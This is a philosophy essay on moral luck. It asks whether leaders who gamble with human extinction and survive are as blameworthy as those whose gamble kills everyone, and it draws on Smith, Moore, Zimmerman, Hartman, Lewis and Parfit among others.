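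### Explaining the harsher verdict

If the two civilizations are equally to blame, we need to explain why so many people feel that the one that died out is worse. Norvin Richards, in *Luck and Desert* (1986), and Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Morality and Bad Luck* (1989), argued that because we can't see into people's minds, we infer how determined or careless they were partly from what happened. A successful murder suggests that the killer was serious, and a crash suggests that the driver was going too fast. We therefore tend to think worse of people whose conduct ends badly, and we are often right to.

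Survival is very weak evidence that a civilization's leaders took care, even though extinction would be strong evidence that they were at fault. Suppose an observer from another planet knows that a civilization is about to run some risk of extinction, and thinks its leaders are equally likely to have been careful, leaving a 1% risk, or reckless, leaving a 10% risk. If everyone dies, the probability that the leaders were reckless rises from 50% to 91%, because reckless leaders were ten times as likely to bring this about. If everyone lives, it falls only to about 48%.

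Our habit of reading fault into bad results explains a harsher verdict on a civilization we know little about. In the paired case we know everything relevant in advance, so the outcome should add nothing. Defenders of the argument have to say that the habit persists even when we have been told the fault was the same. That is plausible, and some experiments support it. But the explanation also has limits in ordinary cases because, as Enoch and Marmor point out, other evidence can outweigh the result. If witnesses saw that Arnold was drunker and driving faster than Brian, we should think Arnold was more reckless, even though only Brian killed anyone.

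Enoch and Marmor rely more on the gap between how much blame people deserve and how others should treat them. The gap is familiar from legal penalties, but they find it in all "blame-related reactions", including public condemnation and remorse. Even if we are right to feel sure that Brian should suffer more than Arnold, we may be wrong to conclude that Brian is more blameworthy.

Henning Jensen argued in 1984 that the lucky and unlucky drivers are equally culpable, but that it would be a mistake to treat them alike. Everyone takes some risks, and a society that severely condemned all of them would demand more care than people can manage. This practical reason for leniency toward the lucky does not apply to gambles with extinction. Hardly anyone has the chance to risk human extinction, and those who do can usually refrain without disrupting their daily lives. We could condemn every such gamble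 severely, whatever the result, without making ordinary life impossible.

Enoch and Marmor have the most trouble with agent-regret, Bernard Williams's term for the regret people feel at what they themselves have caused, even without fault. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A bystander may be just as sad about the death, but the driver has a special relation to it, and we would think something was wrong with him if he felt only what the bystander felt. Enoch and Marmor agree that Brian should feel something that Arnold need not. If the disaster in the paired case took a week to kill everyone, the leaders who caused it ought to feel a kind of horror that week that the survivors' leaders will never feel.

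Enoch and Marmor deny that this makes Brian more blameworthy. Someone can feel agent-regret while knowing that she did nothing wrong, so the feeling cannot reliably measure blame. They also suspect that it often comes from doubt about whether one was careful enough. To test this, they imagine that a hundred people will die unless you pull the right one of two handles. You can pull only one, and you know nothing else about them. You pick the wrong one and the people die. You clearly did nothing wrong, and Enoch and Marmor no longer find it obvious that you ought to feel agent-regret. If you reproached yourself, they would think you irrational or suspect you of confusing regret with remorse.

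Many readers will disagree about the handles and think that anyone who had just picked the wrong one would, and should, be haunted by it. That would weaken the claim that agent-regret comes from doubt. But it would not show that the person was to blame, and an argument from agent-regret against equal blame would need to show that.

### Luck in getting the chance

The control principle applies to every kind of luck, including luck in when someone is born. Suppose that the ministers of a British cabinet in 1750 would have gone ahead with the project if offered the same wealth at the same 10% risk. They were born too early to risk human extinction, but they had no more control over that than the survivors' leaders had over the chance event. They therefore differ from the leaders in the paired case only through circumstantial luck. By the reasoning that made the two civilizations equally blameworthy,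 these ministers are as blameworthy as people who actually gambled with extinction.

Most people find this much harder to accept. Thomson described two judges who would both take a bribe if offered one, but only one of them ever gets an offer. The other has an honest record, so it seems doubtful that he is just as blameworthy.

Zimmerman says yes. With luck in outcomes, he could blame both agents equally for something they had both done, such as driving drunk. The honest judge has done nothing comparable, so Zimmerman separates the scope of his responsibility from its degree. The scope is zero, because there is no bribe to blame him for, but the degree is the same as the corrupt judge's, because he would freely have taken the money. Zimmerman extends this to luck in character as well. If Georg would have shot Henrik had he not been too timid, or too deaf to hear Henrik's insults, he is as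 blameworthy as George, who heard the insults and fired. Zimmerman concedes that this "opens up the floodgates", since it implies that everyone deserves blame and praise for countless things they never did or thought of doing.

Enoch and Marmor also deny that circumstantial luck affects blame, and they attribute our reluctance to accept this to our ignorance of what people would have done in other circumstances. In their example, Green and White separately set out to kill Orange, and White arrives to find that Green has already done it. If Green says that White is just as bad, White can answer that nobody will ever know for sure. The closer someone comes to acting, the better our evidence of what he would have done, and the more inclined we are to condemn him. We know almost nothing about how a cabinet of 1750 would have handled a choice its members could not have imagined.

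Hartman raises several objections to blaming people for what they would have done. One is that it may make everyone infinitely blameworthy, because each person could have faced endlessly many situations and would have behaved badly in a great many of them. What people actually do would then make only a trivial difference to their total blame, which would be a strange thing to tell leaders who are deciding whether to gamble with extinction.

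He also argues that blame for what someone would have done has nothing to address. In his example, Charles enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. If he lost his job, he would bet away the family's savings, and his wife Jan, who somehow knows this, resents him for it. But when people blame someone, they usually protest against the attitude behind what he did. Charles has done nothing and thinks that betting one's savings is wrong, so he has nothing to apologize for. A historian who blamed the cabinet of 1750 for a gamble it never considered would be in Jan's position. The historian could still fairly criticize the ministers for reckless things they did, such as starting a war carelessly.

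It may not even be true that a person would have made a particular choice. If choices are free in the sense that nothing settles them beforehand, it is hard to see what could make it true that a minister would freely have chosen to gamble in a situation he never faced. If his character and the laws of nature do settle his choice, there is a definite answer, but it depends on causes he did not control. Hartman thinks anyone who wants blame to be free of luck has to solve this problem or accept that people are blameworthy for very little, though he does not claim that it refutes Zimmerman.

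Without these facts about what people would have done, the control principle leads back to Nagel's worry that once every kind of luck is excluded, the area a person controls shrinks "to an extensionless point" and nobody is left to blame. Zimmerman avoids this by blaming everyone who would have done wrong. Neither result gives much support to the claim that the survivors' leaders did something terrible and most other people didn't.

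### Stopping at outcomes

Perhaps we can exclude only luck in outcomes. For the paired case, a narrower principle than the one about control is enough. Two agents deserve the same degree of blame if they face the same choice with the same evidence, and make it in the same way for the same reasons. This principle makes the two civilizations equally blameworthy, but it implies nothing about a cabinet in 1750, which never faced the choice.

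There is a reason to stop here, even though luck in circumstances is just as far outside our control as luck in outcomes. Circumstances come before a choice, and outcomes come after it. An examiner does not mark a student on a paper she never sat, but two students who write the same answers to the same paper should get the same mark, even if someone later loses one of the scripts. Patrick Beach (2012), in his dissertation *Moral Luck*, argues similarly about the options that a person's character presents to her. She may not have chosen the options, but she controls which of them she takes, and he thinks this is the kind of control that responsibility requires. Enoch's basketball coach also fits the narrower principle better than the wider one, since we judge her by what she did in her situation and not by what she would have done in a different one.

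Critics reply that this gives up fairness, the main attraction of the control principle. If it is unfair to blame one driver more than another because a pedestrian happened to be there, it is also unfair to blame one judge more than another because someone happened to offer her a bribe. They ask why luck can determine whether someone gets the chance to do wrong but not how much wrong she does.

Philip Swenson suggested a possible answer in 2022. Suppose that Alice comes across a drowning child and has a 90% chance of rescuing him. She will deserve ten units of praise if she does and ninety of blame if she doesn't. Her expected score is zero (90% of 10, minus 10% of 90), the same as that of Claire, who takes a similar walk and meets nobody. So meeting the child gave Alice no unfair advantage, and her score changes only through what she freely does next. By this test, a generation that gains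 the power to risk extinction is not treated unfairly, because it also gains the chance to deserve praise for refusing. In the paired case, however, the chance event comes after the leaders have chosen, when they can do nothing more to affect their score.

Swenson's units are artificial, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if praise and blame always balanced so neatly. The narrower principle needs only the idea that blame is a judgment on how people chose, not the units. People who believe in outcome luck reject that idea because they think what someone brings about counts too. The argument for equal blame can't prove them wrong without relying on intuitions they don't share. But it doesn't require anyone to condemn eighteenth-century ministers for things they never did, which removes one of the most common reasons for rejecting it.

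### Five generations and five companies

Suppose five generations of one civilization each run a 10% risk of extinction for the sake of wealth, with equally good evidence and equally bad reasons. The first four survive and the fifth perishes. The chance of this history is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 6.6%. At the outset, there was a 10% chance that the first generation would perish, a 9% chance that the second would, and a 59% chance that all five would survive.

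On the argument for equal blame, all five generations are equally blameworthy, even though the first four may seem bold and the fifth monstrous. Only the fifth is to blame for the extinction, but this affects the scope of its blame and not the degree. The first generation cannot defend itself by saying that it harmed nobody, because it had no more influence than the fifth over which gamble would fail.

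Real generations would not be so similar. The fifth might have grown careless after four successes, or the first might have had worse evidence. The first generation also risked more, because the next four generations would never have lived if its gamble had failed. These differences existed before the result, so they can affect blame under the control principle. They might well make the first generation more blameworthy than the one that destroyed humanity.

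Suppose that five rival companies each release a dangerous technology in the same month, all with the same evidence and the same 10% risk. The harm takes a year to appear, and then the third company's product kills everyone. Again all five deserve the same blame. In their last days, the directors of the other four companies could truthfully say that their products were harmless, but they had no more right to expect this than the third company's directors did.

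If the harm is immediate, the fourth and fifth companies never get to release anything, like White, who arrived to find Orange already dead. Zimmerman would blame them as much as the others if they would have gone ahead. The narrower principle does not imply this, because they never made the final choice. We can still blame them under it for what they did, such as building the product and deciding to release it, and the difference shrinks the closer they came to releasing it.

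Disasters can also have several causes. Suppose that two companies' products together kill everyone. In one version, either product alone would have been enough, and in the other both were needed. Sara Bernstein, discussing two assassins in similar cases, suggested that people are more responsible for an outcome the more they contribute to it. But philosophers who understand causation as a transfer of energy may conclude that the assassins contribute more when either shot would have killed, while some who define it by what would have happened otherwise may conclude that they contribute more when both shots were needed. Matt Talbert argued in 2024 that we don't need to settle that dispute to know how blameworthy the assassins are, because nobody changes her mind about them after reading a persuasive article on causation. He concludes that if the size of a person's contribution to an outcome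 makes no difference to her blameworthiness, the outcome makes no difference either. Demirtas, in *Against Resultant Moral Luck* (2022), also denies that greater causal responsibility makes anyone more blameworthy. Talbert's argument applies only to how blameworthy someone is, because we may still need a theory of causation to say which company is to blame for which deaths.

### Measuring responsibility by risk

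Two mathematicians who study climate policy have tried to put numbers on such judgments. Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, draw a decision as a tree whose branches are people's choices and chance events. For each choice a group makes, they compare the lowest probability of disaster that it could have secured before the choice with the lowest that it can still secure afterwards. The difference is the risk the group added. Its responsibility is the sum over all its choices:

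*R* = Σ (*p*<sub>after</sub> − *p*<sub>before</sub>)

If the leaders in the paired case could have avoided all risk by refusing the project, the probability was 0 before their choice and 0.1 after it. Their score is 0.1 in both civilizations, because the chance event comes after the last choice and adds nothing to the sum. The measure also excludes risks that nobody could avoid. Leaders who had to choose between a risk of 0.05 from doing nothing and a risk of 0.02 from going ahead would score 0.03 for doing nothing and 0 for going ahead.

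Hiller and Heitzig illustrate the point with someone who sees a stranger drowning and finishes an ice cream before helping. Suppose the stranger has a 30% chance of drowning in the meantime. The score for the delay is 0.3 whether the stranger drowns or stays afloat until the rescuer pulls him out. If the rescuer refuses a second chance to help, that new choice adds to the score.

Hiller and Heitzig decided beforehand that chance events should not alter responsibility, and then looked for formulas that gave that result in their test cases, so their work does not independently support the control principle. They acknowledge that other theorists put more weight on what actually happened. Their work does show that someone can state the principle precisely and apply it to groups without contradiction.

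It also shows that ignoring the outcome is not enough to make a measure sensible. As a benchmark, it uses a rule that holds people responsible only if their choice made the disaster certain. A 10% gamble never does that, so the leaders who wiped out humanity would score zero, just like the survivors' leaders.

The risk that one company or generation adds may depend on what others do, which makes it harder to calculate. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, want to stop people from escaping responsibility by pointing to what others were likely to do. In the versions of their measure that do this best, they consider everything the others might have done and score each person on the case in which that person's choice mattered most. If a majority elects a dangerous candidate, everyone who voted for him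 gets a full score of 1, however the others actually voted, because each took the risk of casting the deciding vote. Likewise, each of the five companies scores 0.1, whichever product turns out to be lethal.

Each of the five generations scores 0.1 as well. Another version of the measure, based on the worst assumptions about everyone else, would give the first generation a lower score. If the four later generations were going to gamble anyway, the total risk would be 34.4% without the first generation's gamble and 41% with it, so the first generation would have added only 6.6 percentage points. Hiller and Heitzig fault this version because it lets people use the wrongs of others as an excuse. Even so, the scores depend on the order in which the generations choose, not on which of them dies.

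Chance does affect a civilization's total score. A civilization that perishes on its second gamble has made two reckless choices and scores 0.2, while one that survives all five gambles scores 0.5. The luckier civilization scores worse because it lived long enough to take three more risks.

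## The argument that the outcome changes what is deserved

Adam Smith thought that results don't change what anyone deserves, but he also explained why people act as if they do. In *Of the Influence of Fortune upon the Sentiments of Mankind*, a section of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he notes that a man who shoots a bird and a man who shoots a person both pull a trigger, so blame can't rest on the bodily movement. It can't rest on the result either, because results depend on fortune, so it must rest on the intention.

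Smith thought our feelings fail to follow this reasoning because pain sets off resentment. People are angry for a moment even at a stone that hurts them, but they soon see that it is a silly target, since resentment is fully satisfied only by something that can feel and that meant the harm. When someone means harm but nobody gets hurt, the usual trigger is missing and resentment is weaker. In Smith's day, a thief caught with his hand in a pocket suffered only disgrace, but one who had taken a handkerchief could be put to death.

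Smith's closest example to the paired case is a man who throws a large stone over a wall into a busy street without looking. He deserves some punishment even if he hits nobody, because he has shown contempt for other people's safety. If the stone killed someone, old Scottish law allowed him to be executed. Smith thought that too severe, but not entirely contrary to how people feel. Executing a man whose stone had hurt nobody would appal everyone, even though he had been just as foolish.

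Smith wrote that when a crime fails, "the joy of our deliverance" softens our sense of how bad it was. The surviving civilization would have even more reason to be lenient, because its leaders' project made people rich, and Smith thought pleasure causes gratitude as readily as pain causes resentment. The citizens might well honor their leaders.

Smith thought this habit useful because, if people resented bad intentions as much as bad deeds, every court would become an inquisition into private thoughts. He also thought that withholding full praise from good intentions pushes people to achieve something, and that the dread of causing harm, even by accident, makes them careful. None of this gives the survivors' leaders a defence, because they did more than think about gambling, and Smith thought acts that put others in immediate fear of harm could properly be punished. The prospect of resentment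 also can't deter leaders from risking extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to resent them.

### Harm as a separate ground of blame

Smith explained the harsher verdict on the civilization that died out, but he did not endorse it. The legal philosopher Michael Moore does endorse verdicts of this kind. He holds that what an offender deserves has two separate grounds, the fault in the choice (which he calls culpability in a narrow sense) and the wrong actually done. The leaders of both civilizations are equally at fault, but only one group destroyed humanity, so on Moore's view that group deserves more blame.

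Moore's favourite argument for this relies on guilt. People feel guiltier about taking an unreasonable risk when it has hurt someone than when it has not, and he thinks this is because they are guiltier. In *Wrongdoing by Results*, Gardner (2012) agrees with Moore that results matter but finds this argument circular. It assumes that the extra guilt is appropriate, which is true only if causing harm does make people guiltier. Moore replies that we can trust a feeling if it is virtuous to have it. Gardner answers that we can't tell whether a feeling is virtuous until we know whether the thought behind it is true. He admits that, having grown up in 1970s Glasgow, he might feel uneasy at seeing two men embrace, but he believes there is nothing wrong with it, so his unease would be a relic of prejudice.

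Smith's theory also predicts that people will feel guiltier after causing harm, even though he thought the lucky and the unlucky equally guilty. We should therefore expect the leaders who had destroyed humanity to feel horror whether Smith or Moore was right.

Gardner has a different argument, developed from a remark by the legal scholar Tony Honoré. If people have no moral reason to bring about good results or avoid bad ones, they have no moral reason to try. So anyone who judges the leaders for trying to get rich at everyone's risk must admit that extinction itself matters. That is surely right, but it may not show that the outcome changes how much blame the leaders deserve. Extinction can be the whole reason the gamble was wrong without making the gamblers more blameworthy if it happens, just as the choice made by Enoch's basketball coach is no worse if the ball misses.

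A more promising argument is that the two sets of leaders committed different offences. In *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, Tiffany (2023) treats the blame someone deserves as proportional to *W* × *R*, where *W* is how wrong the act was and *R*, between 0 and 1, is how responsible the agent was for it. This fits the way people defend themselves, since those who plead self-defence deny that the act was wrong, while those who plead insanity deny being responsible for it. The formula also avoids the problem with multiplying fault by harm, because endangering people can be seriously wrong even when nobody is hurt.

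Tiffany gives the example of two assassins, Villanelle and Oxana, who both shoot at Eve. Villanelle kills her, but a falling chandelier blocks Oxana's bullet. They had equal control over what they did, so *R* is the same for both, but Tiffany thinks killing is a worse wrong than trying to kill. In the paired case, *R* could be 1 for both sets of leaders, while *W* would be higher for ending humanity than for exposing it to a 10% risk.

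The obvious objection is that this moves the luck from responsibility to wrongness without explaining why it should count in either. Tiffany accepts that similar worries will arise about wrongness, but doubts that control matters to it in the same way. This doubt has some merit, since we ordinarily call murder a worse offence than attempted murder without thinking that a murderer needed extra control over the victim's death. But an offence can be worse because more was lost, without the offender deserving more blame. Those who believe in equal blame will say that *W* should measure what the leaders chose to risk. Tiffany's formula works equally well on that reading, so it doesn't show which reading is right.

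### An unfairness people already accept

Moore also argues that all kinds of luck are morally alike. If luck in results cannot affect blame, then luck in circumstances and character cannot either, but at least some of that luck plainly does. Hartman's *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality* defends a weaker version of the argument that does not assume this likeness. It argues against people who accept some kinds of moral luck but reject others as unfair.

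Hartman imagines five women who differ only by luck. One drives home drunk and kills a pedestrian. Another drives just as drunkenly but only hits the kerb. A third gets into her car drunk but it won't start, and a fourth is called in to work and misses the party. The fifth never drives drunk, because a drunk driver killed her father when she was young. Complete fairness would require blaming all five equally. Hartman thinks it would also require people to create themselves from nothing before anyone could fairly blame them, since no one chooses the character she starts with. Few philosophers accept that requirement, and Hartman says that those who don't can't reject luck in results as unfair.

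We can imagine similar cases involving extinction besides the two sets of leaders in the paired case: a government whose machine breaks down on the morning of the launch, a party that would have gone ahead but narrowly lost an election, and a government that abhors such projects only because its ministers grew up after a near-disaster. Anyone who blames the leaders who gambled and survived more than the party that lost the election has let luck make a moral difference.

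Rik Peels tried to distinguish these cases by counting something as luck only if it could easily have failed to happen. By his test, a party that lost by a few hundred votes could be as blameworthy as the government that took office instead, but a cabinet in 1750 could not, because it could not easily have faced such a choice. This matches many people's reactions, but Hartman objects that how close someone came to facing the choice has nothing to do with fairness. The cabinet had no more control over when it governed than the party had over the few hundred votes it lost by.

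He then suggests two conditions that blame must meet to be minimally fair. What someone is blamed for must depend at least partly on her own free choice, and she must have had a fair opportunity to avoid it. Blaming the drunk driver who killed someone meets both conditions, since she could have arranged another way home and could foresee what might happen. Blaming the leaders who destroyed humanity also meets both, since nobody forced them to go ahead, they knew the odds, and a safer version was five years away.

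Meeting these conditions for blame does not show how much blame is due, though. Zimmerman could agree that the leaders are fairly to blame for the extinction and still deny that the extinction makes them more blameworthy. Hartman's argument also works only against people who reject outcome luck because they think it is unfair. The narrower principle, which compares only people who made the same choice, need not rest on fairness. Hartman recognises that some philosophers reject outcome luck for reasons other than fairness, and answers them elsewhere.

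### A gamble they could have declined

If any kind of luck can fairly affect blame, luck in a gamble someone chose to take is a good candidate. Michael Otsuka's *Moral Luck: Optional, Not Brute* (2009) takes a distinction that Ronald Dworkin made about wealth and applies it to blame. Brute luck is luck that people cannot avoid, like being struck by a meteorite, and option luck is the outcome of a gamble they could have declined. Otsuka argues that it isn't unfair for option luck to affect how blameworthy someone is, but he rejects the idea that brute luck can affect it.

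This suits the paired case well. The leaders could have refused the project, and by going ahead they accepted a 10% chance of becoming the people who ended humanity. Those whose gamble failed can hardly complain about being blamed for an outcome they had been warned about. The cabinet of 1750 never faced such a choice, but through no doing of its own, so its innocence would be brute luck. Hartman similarly argues that people can't choose how hard their moral tests will be, but they can avoid the risk of causing a terrible result by not doing things that might foreseeably lead to one.

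The distinction is less clear when every option is dangerous. The civilization discussed earlier faces a 5% chance of extinction, which it could replace with a 2% risk from a project of its own. Declining the project would still leave it in danger. If the project kills everyone, the leaders' luck is at most partly optional, so Otsuka's reasoning gives much less support for blaming them as destroyers. We would probably not blame them much anyway, because they chose the safer course.

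Luck egalitarians, who think inequalities due to luck are unjust, disagree about whether choosing a gamble makes its results fair. In *An Argument for All Luck Egalitarianism*, Knight discusses Stephanie, who is ruined by a very unlucky investment, and Fiona, who sets about burning down her own house. A theory that objects only to brute luck gives neither a claim to help, since Stephanie could have kept her money out of the stock market. Yet many people feel that Stephanie, unlike Fiona, has been treated unfairly. The same doubt applies to blame. If two people knowingly take the same risk for the same reason, it isn't obvious that one deserves to end up so much worse off.

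If Stephanie has no complaint, it is because investors know that markets pay some people and ruin others. The leaders knew that their project might destroy humanity, but the dispute is about whether they would be more blameworthy if it did. Otsuka's distinction may show that it would be fair for blame to depend on how the gamble turns out, but we would still need a reason to think that it does.

### How large the difference would be

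If the outcome does affect blame, the size of the effect depends on how blame grows with harm and with risk.

The simplest proposal is to measure the survivors' wrong by the 800 million deaths they could expect to cause, and the unlucky leaders' wrong by the eight billion deaths they did cause. The unlucky leaders would then deserve ten times as much blame. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000, and the unlucky leaders would deserve a million times as much blame.

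Moore's view suggests adding instead of multiplying. Suppose a drunk driver deserves one unit of blame for his recklessness and another if he kills someone. If we gave the leaders a thousand units for their recklessness and another unit for each death, those who caused the extinction would deserve about eight million times as much blame as the survivors' leaders, who would look almost innocent by comparison. But this counts every death while barely counting the number of people put at risk. If we instead give one unit for each person exposed to the 10% risk and another for each person killed, the survivors' leaders deserve eight billion units and the leaders who caused the extinction deserve sixteen billion. The latter are then twice as blameworthy, as with the drivers, and the survivors' leaders still deserve eight billion times as much blame as a drunk driver who kills no one.

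Anyone who thinks blame grows with each death caused should also think it grows with each life endangered, or explain why not. Otherwise, a generation that risked human extinction and survived would seem only trivially guilty compared with one that caused it, merely because the harm the survivors escaped causing was so large.

Blame might instead grow more slowly as the harm increases. If one death counts for one unit of blame and each tenfold increase in deaths adds another, eight billion deaths come to about 10.9 units. Treating the survivors' wrong as equivalent to 800 million deaths gives 9.9 units, so the outcome raises the blame by only about 10%. The drawback is that a leader who has killed a billion people adds almost nothing to his blame by killing a million more.

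Or blame might have a maximum. Tiffany places wrongness on a scale from least wrong to most wrong, but also warns against expecting exact quantities, since what someone deserves may be fixed only within a range. It is unclear what would justify a maximum. The limits on how much a person can suffer and how long they can live restrict punishment rather than blame. A limit on how much malice or indifference a human being is capable of, if there is one, would restrict the fault in people's choices. Someone who thinks the harm itself adds to blame would still have to explain why more harm should eventually stop adding to it.

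A ceiling on blame could also remove the difference that the outcome makes, when it was meant only to limit it. Knowingly exposing eight billion people to a 10% chance of death for money must be close to the worst thing a government could do short of destroying them on purpose. If that gamble already earns the maximum blame, extinction can't add any more. Anyone who sets the ceiling higher has to explain what a reckless leader could do to reach it.

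We can't tell from these sums which rule is correct. But under each of the more plausible rules, the leaders of a generation that survives deserve a great deal of blame, even if leaders whose gamble ends in extinction deserve more. To find the survivors' leaders nearly innocent, we would have to discount the risk they imposed while counting every death at full weight.

### Regret and responsibility

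Some philosophers think the difference between the lucky and the unlucky lies in something other than blame. Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through no fault of his own, has a special reason for regret. Williams also used the painter Gauguin to argue that success or failure can change how people are able to see their own past choices. Smith had earlier described a man who accidentally kills someone and feels "piacular, though not guilty", meaning in need of atonement, as if he had stepped on holy ground by mistake. If the victim's family is poor, he takes them under his protection. Smith called the same sort of feeling in Oedipus a "fallacious sense of guilt".

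Susan Wolf argues in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001) that two equally reckless drivers are equally blameworthy even if only one of them kills someone, but that something would be wrong with that driver if he took no more interest in the death than anybody else. She thinks he would lack a virtue that has no name, the willingness to accept responsibility for one's actions and their consequences without insisting on the exact limits of one's fault. Like generosity, it involves offering more than others could strictly demand. According to Gardner, Wolf thinks the heavier guilt people feel after causing harm combines guilt for the choice with agent-regret for the result. Moore replies that people do not usually confuse the two, and Gardner agrees.

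Wolf could be right about the virtue even if she is wrong about the feelings. Hartman separately accepts that a driver who kills someone ought to apologise to the family and try to make amends, and that these duties would exist even if outcomes never affected the degree of blame. If the disaster in the paired case had taken a week, the leaders who caused it should have told people what was happening, admitted that they caused it, and done whatever they could for the dying. The surviving civilization's leaders would have had no such duties, which is a large moral difference but is compatible with equal blame.

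After that week, though, leaders could not have done most of what Wolf's virtue normally requires of people who have done terrible harm, such as compensating the victims' families. A leader who meant to take responsibility if things went wrong was therefore promising something he could not have delivered.

### A lottery among the equally guilty

Punishment might depend on results even if results don't change what the guilty deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes H. L. A. Hart asking why a criminal "who may be equally dangerous and equally wicked" should be punished less because the crime failed by accident. David Lewis offered an answer in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989).

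Lewis suggested that ordinary law, which punishes murder more than attempted murder, could be understood as a kind of lottery. In an explicit version, a court would make everybody convicted of attempted murder draw lots, with a heavy penalty for the losers and a light one for the rest. Equally guilty people would face the same odds, so in one sense they would all receive the same punishment, which is exposure to a risk of the heavy penalty. If the odds matched the risk that each offender imposed on his victim, the court would not need to draw lots. It could use the outcome of the crime instead, and give the heavy penalty to offenders whose victims died. Lewis was less sure that such a lottery would be just.

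This defence of existing law is attractive because it agrees with the control principle about blame. It holds that the unlucky murderer is no worse than the lucky one and is punished more only because of luck. Critics can object that giving offenders equal odds does not treat them equally, since one may spend decades in prison and the other only a few years.

The lottery cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the heavy penalty or to serve it. Suppose the law sets thirty years in prison for leaders who wipe out humanity and no punishment for leaders who take the risk and survive. Leaders who take a 10% risk would nominally face a 10% chance of thirty years, or three years on average, but they would have no actual chance of going to prison.

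A government that wanted to keep Lewis's lottery would have to hold it among the survivors. It could draw lots in court, giving each guilty leader a one-in-ten chance of thirty years in prison, or it could sentence every one of them to three years. Most people would find drawing lots grotesque, which suggests that they don't think of ordinary punishment as a lottery. The alternative is to punish the leaders for taking the gamble.

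### What the survivors should feel

The survivors' leaders can't have agent-regret for a disaster that never happened, but they can feel guilty for risking it. If the argument for equal blame is right, they should feel as guilty as the leaders who destroyed humanity. On Moore's view, they may feel somewhat less guilty, but they should still feel very guilty.

The survivors' leaders probably won't feel the full guilt of what they did. Adam Smith describes a man who had resolved on a crime until an accident put it out of his power. The man knows his heart was as guilty as if he had gone through with it, yet his good fortune reduces or removes his sense of guilt. He thanks Heaven all his life for the escape, and remembers the danger as one remembers nearly falling over a precipice. The leaders have less excuse for feeling this way, because they did what they set out to do and extinction simply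 didn't follow. If they remember the launch as a time when they were in danger, they have forgotten that they caused it.

Guilt over the choice calls for different actions than regret over a death. The leaders can admit publicly that the odds were 10% and that they overrode people who objected. They can also publish their scientists' warnings and give up the power to take such a risk again. If they claim credit for the new wealth, they should accept responsibility for how they got it, because Wolf's virtue can hardly be limited to welcome consequences.

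Other citizens had no part in the decision, and those who fought it have nothing to apologise for. Some may still feel ashamed of what their government did in their name. Hartman notes that even innocent children of prominent Nazi officers felt guilt and shame, and treats this as a moral taint that people can acquire through luck alone. The leaders' grandchildren might feel a milder taint when they inherit the money. They would not be to blame for the gamble, but they could keep an honest record of it and refuse to treat its outcome as a reason to gamble again.

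## Whether a good result can justify the gamble afterwards

The survivors' leaders could go further than asking for less blame and claim that they did the right thing because the project worked. Everyone is alive, they could say, and waiting for the safer version, as their critics wanted, would have made people rich five years later and, as things turned out, no safer.

The defence depends on what makes an action right. On the factual standard, whether an action is right depends on the facts, including any that nobody knows. On the evidential standard, it depends on the agent's evidence, and on the belief-based standard, it depends on the agent's beliefs. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, defends the belief-based standard, but observes that consequentialists, Kantians and virtue ethicists have traditionally stated their theories in factual form. Classic consequentialism,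 for example, requires people to do what will actually produce the best results, even when their evidence favours a different action.

Suppose you take a sweet from a baby and throw it in the dirt for your own amusement. Without knowing it, you have saved the child's life, because the sweet contained a deadly poison. *Not knowing everything that matters*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives this example in discussing Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). Throwing the sweet away was good judged by the facts, but mean judged by your evidence or your beliefs. Parfit thought that people should make all of these judgments, and that "wrong" has a different sense in each.

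### The doctor's three drugs

The best-known argument against the factual standard is a case that Frank Jackson published in 1991. A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve the complaint but not completely cure it. She also has two other drugs, one that would cure him completely and one that would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Clearly she should prescribe the safe drug. But if the facts alone determine what is right, she ought to prescribe the drug that would cure him completely.

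The main difficulty here is that, on the factual standard, Jill would be doing wrong knowingly if she prescribed the safe drug, and not just by mistake, as anyone might. She is certain that a better drug is available. To have any chance of acting rightly by that standard, she would have to gamble with John's life.

In *Moral Decision Guides*, Holly Smith (2022) assigns a value of 50 to a complete cure, 40 to a partial cure, and −100 to John's death. Each risky drug is equally likely to cure him completely or kill him, so its expected value is −25. The safe drug is certain to cure him partially, so its expected value is 40.

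*A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* (Kiesewetter, 2012) describes a similar case that Parfit used, with more lives at stake. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, the water is rising, and the rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in. If the rescuers flood one shaft, they have a 50% chance of saving all the miners and a 50% chance of killing them all. If they flood both, they will certainly save ninety. In the fact-relative sense of "ought", they ought to flood the empty shaft, yet the only responsible choice is to flood both. Parfit concluded that people deciding what to do can ignore this sense of "ought".

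Kiesewetter thinks this is a problem for Parfit, who also held that only facts give people reasons to act. If so, it is hard to see why people must make decisions by an "ought" they may have no reason to follow. Kiesewetter also finds a flaw in Parfit's definition of an act as wrong relative to someone's beliefs if it would be wrong were those beliefs true. The rescuers' beliefs are true but incomplete, and the definition doesn't explain why they should flood both shafts. The leaders in the paired case also believed nothing false, because the risk really was 10%. An evidential standard therefore has to count risks directly, and can't rely only on what would be right if the agent's beliefs were true.

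Defenders of the factual standard can point to how Jill might respond if a better-informed colleague later told her which drug would have cured John. She might say, "I should have prescribed that one", and this seems true. Spelman agrees that it is true, but denies that it means she failed in her duty. Jill would not say that she had violated a moral obligation by giving John the safe drug.

The same test works for gambles with extinction. If the leaders of a third civilization refused the project and later learned that it would have succeeded, they might say they should have gone ahead, as people say they should have backed the winning horse. But they would hardly say they had done wrong by not risking eight billion lives. So when the survivors say their leaders were right to launch, they may mean only that launching turned out better than waiting would have, which nobody disputes.

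### Graham's defence of the facts

In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, the philosopher Peter Graham defends the factual standard, with qualifications, by separating wrongness from blame. In his example, Gomez is looking for her wallet, and Chen can help by turning on the light. Chen has no way of knowing that the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. Graham says that a defender of the factual standard can call flipping the switch wrong without blaming Chen. Chen would even be blameworthy for leaving the light off, because as far as she knew, she would be refusing to help for no reason.

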